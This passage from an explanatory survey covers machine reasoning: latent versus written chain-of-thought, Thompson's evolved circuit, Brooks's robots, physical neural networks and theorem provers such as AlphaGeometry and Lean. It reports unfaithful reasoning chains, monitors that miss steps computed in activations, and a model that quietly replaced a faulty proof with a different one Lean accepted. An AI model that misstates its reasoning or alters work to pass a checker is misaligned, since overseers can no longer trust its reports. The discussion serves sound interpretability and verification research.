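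Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each of their models to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in latent vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On GSM8k, latent reasoning was between 5.9 points better and 2.4 points worse than answering immediately, while written reasoning beat it by 3.5 to 29.3 points. The advantage of latent vectors in mathematics may therefore also depend partly on training.

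### Reading the steps back out

Where latent vectors do matter, people can often read them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten highest-scoring tokens and searched these for the steps of a known correct solution. In the puzzle problem above, 30 appeared in an early vector, 40 in a later one and 70 near the end, in the expected order. They found a complete solution for 65 to 93% of the mathematics problems that the models solved correctly, depending on the model.

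Searching ten tokens per vector may sometimes find the right numbers by chance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also developed a method that doesn't require the solution. It proposes a step that a vector might encode, changes the question and checks whether the vector's tokens change as they should if the vector encodes that step. For instance, if a vector encodes 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should replace 30 with 40. The method verified a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

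Like AlphaZero's activations, these latent vectors have meanings that nobody required them to have. The staged training probably encourages this, because the model first learns the steps in words. Li and colleagues measured how much changing one step affects each later step. In written reasoning, a change mainly affected the next step, but in latent reasoning its effect often skipped several steps. In Coconut, the effect often went straight from an early vector to the last one. So the decoded steps may look like an ordinary solution without showing how the model connects them.

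### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

The words in a written chain have public meanings, so a reader can find a mistake in it without a probe. But the chain explains an answer only if it is faithful, meaning that its stated steps produced the answer. Hao and colleagues cite studies in which chains were unfaithful, as do Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Suppose a chemistry question comes with the remark that a professor favours answer B. A model might choose B because of the remark and then write a plausible argument about molecules. Only removing the remark, not the argument, would then change the answer.

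Dilgren and Wiegreffe also applied their early-stopping test, which cuts off the final steps of reasoning, to models that reason in writing. This gives one measure of faithfulness. On the logic tasks, these models needed between 47 and 98% of their written reasoning to reach a stable answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that a written-reasoning model favoured the correct next category in the early steps and the final answer only at the end. In both studies, models made more use of written steps than of latent vectors. But these were small models trained on step-by-step solutions, and a large model may solve an easy question internally before it writes anything.

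A model can also need the text without using its content. Identical pause markers carry no information about a problem, yet they raised accuracy from 21.6 to 24.1% in the GSM8k comparison, presumably because they give the network more positions at which to compute. A stricter test is to change a step. If someone replaces 30 with 31 in the written solution to the puzzle problem, a model that relies on the text should answer 71. If it still answers 70, it must have got the 30 from somewhere else.

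Even a chain that passes this test can be incomplete. In the earlier example, Claude used "spider" as an intermediate step without writing the word. A monitor that reads only the written chain can miss steps the model computes in its activations.

Written reasoning was still standard in 2026. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe training on written chains as a crucial part of how developers build language models, citing OpenAI and DeepSeek. The main drawback of written reasoning is the computation it takes, since many of the best models write thousands of tokens per question. Because reasoning in latent vectors could take less computation, some researchers have called on developers to preserve reasoning that people can monitor. Most experiments with latent vectors have used models with no more than a few billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what a much larger model would do.

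Dilgren and Wiegreffe are fairly optimistic, because current latent reasoning seems to follow steps that people can understand. However, their method verifies the fewest steps when the answer is wrong, which is when a person would most want to read them. A failure to find any steps could still be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

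## Reasoning that uses the physical world in evolved circuits and robots

Fixed rules of arithmetic determine what happens to MuZero's hidden states and a language model's latent vectors, however hard these are to read. The non-formal class also includes systems that reason partly through physical processes, like the program that compared two distances with a rope. An electronic circuit from the 1990s is a less contrived example, because nobody planned for it to use physics this way.

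### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson used artificial evolution to produce a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing bits into the chip's memory. Engineers normally use such chips for digital logic, where each cell combines 0s and 1s. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole arrangement.

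The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch abruptly between high and low. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks during each wave, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal would have to pass through more than 20,000 cells to be delayed by 0.1 milliseconds, the length of one wave of the higher tone. Many people thought that 100 cells could not tell the tones apart.

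The evolution worked as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst.
3. It gave a string a higher score the more the average output differed between the two tones.
4. It kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring of high-scoring strings. Most offspring combined parts of two parents, and each had 2.7 random changes on average. The computer then tested the new strings in the same way.

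Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson had failed in earlier attempts where he scored only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, probably because small improvements did not change that score.

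### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could at constant values without making the circuit perform worse. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them affected it. Freezing one in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but freezing another severely disrupted the circuit, even though the result it computed was not sent to any other cell. These cells must influence their neighbours in some way the wiring diagram doesn't show, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

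The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly within about 5°C of 31°C, the range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit can measure time only through properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature.

When Thompson moved the final population of 50 strings to another corner of the same chip, the best string lost about 7% of its score. Another string scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model. Thompson suggested testing every string on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerate these differences would survive.

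### What the logic diagram leaves out

One can draw the evolved circuit as an ordinary diagram of logic gates. A gate is a small amplifier whose output normally goes quickly to fully high or fully low. The diagram is accurate as long as every gate has time to settle before its inputs change, and digital designers usually use a clock to ensure this. In Thompson's circuit, several signals loop back to where they started without a clock to delay them.

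Later tests showed that the diagram does not explain how the circuit distinguishes long pulses from short ones. The circuit responds correctly even to a single pulse, setting its output according to the pulse's length. But the diagram predicts, and measurements of the chip confirmed, that every loop in the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse and stays still until the pulse ends. A long pulse and a short one should therefore leave all the gates in the same state and lead to the same output. Yet in the real circuit, the output takes the right value for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end.

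So the length of the pulse must leave some physical trace that isn't a pattern of 0s and 1s. It might be a charge that slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate ancestor, which did not respond to frequency.

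The unknown trace may still be a representation, because it depends on the length of the pulse and the circuit uses it. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and other parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to the wires that carry these signals and seem to fine-tune their delays. We can reasonably say that the oscillation means "long pulse" or "short pulse", although no one chose that meaning, so a non-formal system can have meaningful states.

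It is less clear that the circuit is non-formal. Equations for all the voltages, charges and fields on the chip might predict its output, and a program that solved them would be a formal system doing the same job. The circuit is non-formal only if we take its rules to be those of digital logic. Similarly, a language model's class depends on whether we take neurons, directions or words as its units.

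### The world as its own best model

Thompson's circuit came to depend on physics by accident, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended relying on the world deliberately. Many robots of the 1970s and 1980s used their sensors to build an internal model of their surroundings, planned with it, and then carried out the plan. Such a model takes time to build, and it becomes wrong as soon as someone moves a chair. Brooks proposed that the robot instead look again whenever it needs to know where the chair is. In a passage that the blog A History of AI quotes, he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and includes every detail.

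His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors to measure distances and an odometer to track its own movement. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* reproduces part of Brooks's description of it. Allen had three layers of control, all running at the same time:

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then hurry away.
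2. The next layer made it wander, by choosing a random direction about every ten seconds.
3. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, using the odometer to check progress.

The robot Allen added the direction set by a higher layer to the direction set by its lowest layer. Suppose the wandering layer outputs a move east, (1, 0), while a table ahead makes the avoidance layer output (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is (0.4, 0.8), so Allen veers north and passes the table without using a map of the room or a plan for getting around tables.

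Brooks wanted robots to use maps eventually. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists eight levels of competence, and Allen's three layers correspond to the lowest three. At the fourth level a robot builds a map to plan routes, and at the eighth it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. A historical review, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks complaining that critics wrongly thought he rejected all representation. He rejected traditional AI's schemes, which required a robot to track every individual object in a central model.

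Johnston and Williams put Brooks's robots in the unconstrained class and only his larger programme in the non-formal class. The robots do little more than react. For example, the rules in his robot Allen turn sonar readings into movements, and the room only supplies the readings. The larger programme holds that higher intelligence arises from a complex interaction between such reactions and the environment, and that a mind without a body is impossible. The environment would then be part of the reasoning, as the rope was.

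The distinction makes sense, but Allen seems to fit a narrower class than the unconstrained one. Johnston and Williams say that reactive robots lack semantic interpretability because they don't model the world, or do so only partially. Yet they put industrial robots in the context-free class because each variable in the controller has a meaning, and their examples include the current reading of a distance sensor. Allen's sonar readings and the directions its layers compute have equally clear meanings, even though it has no map of the room.

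### Physical neural networks and robot scientists

More recent work deliberately uses physical systems to compute, and trains them much as one trains a neural network. In 2022 Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues built what they called physical neural networks from a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker, an analog electronic circuit, and laser pulses passing through a crystal. For the plate, they encoded the input and a set of adjustable numbers in the signal to the loudspeaker. The vibrations mixed these, and the researchers used the measured result as the output of a layer.

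Training a network normally requires knowing how a small change to each adjustable number would affect the error, but nobody has an exact formula for a vibrating plate. The team therefore ran the real device to get its output and error, and used an approximate digital model only to work out which way to adjust the numbers. Because the error came from the real device, the model's inaccuracies did not build up from layer to layer as they would in a pure simulation.

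The plate classified images of handwritten digits with about 87% accuracy, the electronic circuit with 93%, and the optical system, which worked together with a digital computer, with 97%. A simple linear program on an ordinary computer gets about 92% on the same images, so these results show that the method works, but not that it is better. Researchers hope that physical devices could eventually do such calculations faster or with less energy.

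An agent that runs experiments uses the world more loosely. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot scientist that proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes, then tested its proposals by growing yeast. The team confirmed Adam's conclusions manually. One could regard the yeast as a source of data, since Adam's program chose an experiment and received measurements, just as a robot receives readings from its odometer. But Johnston and Williams count building a physical prototype as non-formal reasoning, and growing a strain of yeast to see what happens is hard to distinguish from that. Many experiments lie between the clear cases of the rope and the odometer.

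### Can physics compute what programs can't?

Some functions are uncomputable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A physical process would take reasoning beyond formal systems in the strongest sense only if it could help with such a problem.

Johnston and Williams mention true randomness as something a system might need from its environment. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that giving a machine a fair coin doesn't enlarge the set of functions it can compute. Suppose a machine that tosses coins gives the right answer with a probability of two thirds. An ordinary program can work through all possible sequences of tosses in order of length and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer. It can stop once one answer has more than half of the total probability, because that answer must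 be right. This may take very long, since even ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. The proof also covers biased coins whose bias a program can compute. A coin with an uncomputable bias could add new functions, but nobody knows how to make one for a useful purpose.

Randomness can still help against an opponent. If someone has a copy of a program that plays rock-paper-scissors by fixed rules, they can beat it in every round. A program that picks its moves evenly using a truly random source loses only a third of the rounds on average. This advantage comes from being unpredictable, which doesn't help a program work out whether a given sentence is true.

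Physics that a program can simulate adds no new functions either. Quantum computers, probably the most impressive example, can factor large numbers much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer could get the same results with enough time and memory. The environment can extend what a small robot can do. A robot with a few fixed rules and an endless road on which to make and erase marks could carry out any computation, but it would be a Turing machine with the road as its tape, and so as formal as any program.

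In *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose made a stronger claim, that the brain must use some physical process that no program can simulate. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a true sentence that it can't prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such sentences are true, so their thinking can't be a formal system. Critics reply that Gödel's sentence is only guaranteed to be true if the system is consistent. If some enormous formal system described everything a mathematician could ever prove, she might have no way to tell that it was consistent, and then she couldn't see that its Gödel sentence was true. Penrose's proposal also requires new physics, and Johnston and Williams themselves describe the quantum effects he relies on as unspecified, so it is weak support for a wider class.

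Their own argument for the non-formal class is that no agent inside the universe could describe it in enough detail. This would hold even if the whole universe were computable. For example, a 250 g cup of coffee contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and storing one byte for each would take about 400 billion 20-terabyte drives. A computer that stored the exact state of the universe would also have to store the state of its own memory.

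Whether this makes the non-formal class more powerful depends on how one reads a footnote in which Johnston and Williams define a finite formal system as one that a finite agent within the universe can describe. If the description only has to be finite, physics that can be simulated adds no power. If the description must also fit in the universe, a system that uses the physical world can solve problems that no permitted program can. But this size limit also affects the narrower classes. For example, the table of stored answers that lets a context-free program solve any finite set of problems may be too large to fit.

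Not knowing the relevant physics often limits a simulation long before the size of the system does. A computer could easily store a number for every transistor in Thompson's 32 cells, but the simulation of his circuit failed because nobody knew which physical effect to include. The evolutionary process could exploit that effect without anyone identifying it.

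## Theorem provers that combine symbols, diagrams and neural networks

People can check a mathematical proof even when it is hard to explain how someone found it. A program can therefore search for a proof with diagrams or neural networks, which may mislead it, and use symbolic rules for the final check. Researchers have built theorem provers this way since the 1950s.

### A diagram that rules out dead ends

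In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM described a program that proved theorems of school geometry. It worked backwards from the theorem to the given facts, looking for subgoals, which are statements that would imply the one it had to prove. Most subgoals do not lead to a proof, so Gelernter supplied a diagram as coordinates, and the program discarded any subgoal that was false in the diagram.

Suppose a parallelogram has the corners A (0, 0), B (5, 0), C (7, 3) and D (2, 3), and its diagonals cross at M. The program has to prove that AM = CM. Two lengths are equal if they are matching sides of congruent triangles, so it considers four pairs of triangles:

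| Subgoal: these triangles are congruent | This requires | Lengths in the diagram | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMB and CMB | AB = CB | 5 and 3.6 | Discard |
| AMD and CMD | AD = CD | 3.6 and 5 | Discard |
| AMB and CMD | AB = CD | 5 and 5 | Keep |
| AMD and CMB | AD = CB | 3.6 and 3.6 | Keep |

The third subgoal leads to a proof. AB and CD are opposite sides of a parallelogram, so they are equal and parallel. Because they are parallel, the angles at A and C are equal, and so are those at B and D. The triangles therefore match in two angles and the side between them.

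Discarding subgoals is safe because a theorem holds in every figure that fits the given facts. If *H* stands for those facts, *g* for a subgoal and *D* for a diagram that satisfies *H*, then *H* ⊨ *g* implies that *g* is true in *D*. So if *g* is false in *D*, it can't follow from *H*. (The program has to allow for rounding, or it might discard a true subgoal.)

A statement that is true in the diagram may still be false in general, because a diagram shows one particular figure. If Gelernter had drawn a parallelogram with four equal sides, AB would have equalled CB, and the program would have kept the first subgoal and wasted time on it. A program that accepted the diagram as proof would have derived the false result that every parallelogram has four equal sides.

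Gelernter's program did take some minor facts from the diagram, for example that three points don't lie on one line. It listed these in its proofs as assumptions based on the diagram, so strictly speaking the proofs had gaps. Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, took the program as a prototype and generalised the method to other kinds of statements and models.

### A language model that adds points

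Some proofs need a point that the original figure doesn't contain. Suppose AB = AC in a triangle ABC, and a program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the program can only compare two different triangles, it can't prove this from the original figure, which contains only one. But if it adds the midpoint D of BC, it can compare triangles ABD and ACD. Their corresponding sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

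AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses a language model to suggest such points:

1. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the given facts until nothing new follows.
2. If the goal is among the conclusions, the engine traces back the steps that led to it, and these form the proof.
3. Otherwise, the language model suggests another point, and the engine starts again with the larger figure.

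The language model learned from 100 million artificial examples. To make them, the developers generated random figures, used the engine to derive conclusions, and traced each one back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, the model learned to suggest that point.

A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a false theorem look true, as long as the suggested point exists and the engine works correctly. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) warns that bugs in AlphaGeometry may have led to incorrect proofs. The paper introduces a rival system, HAGeo, whose proofs a former gold medallist checked by hand.

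One can see how much the language model contributes by comparing scores on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Trieu Trinh and colleagues, who developed AlphaGeometry, reported how well their engine did without the model. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tests a symbolic program built around Wu's method, which translates a figure into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, which has one neural network that suggests constructions and another, the value model, that estimates how promising they are.

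| System | Source of extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Hand-written rules | 18 |
| Symbolic program with Wu's method | None | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 |
| HAGeo, random version | Random choice | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | Language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written rules | 28 |
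| TongGeometry without its value model | Neural network | 28 |
| TongGeometry | Two neural networks | 30 |

With its language model, AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems than its engine could alone. But HAGeo got the same score with random points, so much of the benefit may come from adding any points, rather than from choosing them well. Random points might not have worked as well in AlphaGeometry, though, because the two systems also differ in their engines and in how they search. Learned judgment may matter most for hard problems, since TongGeometry's value model was instrumental in solving the two most difficult ones.

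Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, presented an improved system that solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. They used a stronger language model, a better engine, and several searches that share results, and they extended the formal language to express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The old system therefore solved about 82% of the problems it could express, and the new one about 95%. If only the formal language had improved, and the additional problems were no harder than the rest, the total would have risen to about 72%, so the extended language may account for more than half of the gain.

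### How Lean checks a proof

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people can state theorems from almost any area of mathematics and have every step of a proof checked. Here is a very small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*", then "*q* and *p*" follows, and the second line is the proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, checks that `h.right` proves *q* and `h.left` proves *p*, so together, in that order, they prove "*q* and *p*". If someone wrote `⟨h.left, h.right⟩` instead, the kernel would reject the proof, because the first part would prove *p* where a proof of *q* is required.

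Longer proofs consist of many steps this simple. People usually write them with tactics, which are commands that generate the steps. The kernel checks whatever a tactic generates, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. The keyword `sorry` lets an author leave a gap to fill later, so a reader has to check that a finished proof doesn't depend on it or on extra axioms.

Lean proofs fit the symbolic class because every name in them has a definite meaning, though a name such as *h* can mean something else in another theorem. Lean's kernel checks proofs using only the form of their symbols, and the rules in Harnad's symbol systems also depend only on form.

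AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, combines Lean with a neural network that suggests the next tactic. A search explores the suggestions, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts, much as AlphaZero learned from games. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on a set of 80 million formal problems. When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on those before trying again.

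AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

Lean's checks eliminate hallucinations from the proofs but not from the translations, so the lectures' claim that they eliminate hallucinations completely is too strong. A garbled translation does little harm in training, because the network can still learn from proving the garbled theorem. It matters much more when someone wants a particular problem solved, and people translated the 2024 competition problems by hand.

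### Proofs in ordinary language

Lean can grade millions of attempts automatically, but experts have to read proofs written in ordinary language. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month later, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems of that year's IMO, a gold-medal result. The model worked under the competition's time limits without Lean or any other tools, and three former medallists graded its written proofs. Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level that year with proofs in ordinary language.

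Research problems are harder to grade. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten of them in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It then began releasing Lean proofs along with the written ones. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model supplied the arguments, and people at OpenAI helped write up the results and translate them into Lean.

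On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof describes a fluid whose velocity grows without limit in a finite time. According to company figures collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 hours to produce a Lean version.

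On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of whose proofs needed repairs.

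Lean would catch a mistake like a sign error, but only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as about 42%. It also quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

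OpenAI handled its next major claims more cautiously. It released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are, with a Lean version. Inc. Russia names three experts who agreed to examine it, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. But the company withheld a 1,147-page proof about quantum field theory while a committee of physicists studied it.

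### Trusting a result without understanding the search

A proof that Lean has checked is an interpretable result, because each step has a meaning and follows from earlier ones. People can trust it however the system found it. For the process to be interpretable, people would also have to be able to tell why the system searched where it did. AlphaGeometry's proof about the triangle shows that the midpoint works, but not what in the language model's activations led it to suggest the midpoint. The benchmark comparisons only measure how much the suggestions help.

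People can use a theorem without knowing how the system found it, but the process matters for predicting which problems the system will get wrong and for knowing whose ideas it used. A Lean proof can't settle disputes about whose ideas were used. For example, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

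A record of the model's reasoning might help, although a written chain of thought can leave out or misstate what produced the answer. For its October manuscripts, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the reasoning for only ten families (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). It didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

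People may not understand a proof as a whole even when every step has a meaning. Wu's method, for example, can prove a geometry theorem with pages of algebra in which every symbol is defined, but a reader may still not see why the theorem is true.

### What Lean's approval leaves open

If a written proof comes with a Lean proof, it is tempting to assume that Lean has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this can be wrong. In one test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that

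*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, although *p*(0) = 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). GPT-6 Astra used the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true all along, but the proof that Lean checked was not the one the model had been given.

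Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of one function to control *m* derivatives of another, while the closest Lean estimate needs *m* + 5. The Lean estimate is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the paper's. They explain that a model which revises its translation until Lean accepts it has no incentive to preserve the original argument, especially if that argument is wrong. They don't claim the paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

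Even a perfect Lean proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement is that for every number *n* there is a larger twin prime:

∀*n* ∃*p* (*p* > *n* ∧ *p* is prime ∧ *p* + 2 is prime)

If the author forgets the condition *p* > *n*, Lean will accept a trivial proof that always chooses *p* = 3, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

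Someone has to read the formal statement and all the definitions it uses to rule out such mistakes, but they don't have to read the proof, which is usually much longer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the company's formal Navier–Stokes statements match those of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize.

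Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, since this is even harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will stop. Their result is about mathematical texts in general, so it doesn't prevent experts from agreeing on what a particular statement means. But they have to do this themselves, because Lean's kernel has access only to the formal statement, not to what its author meant.
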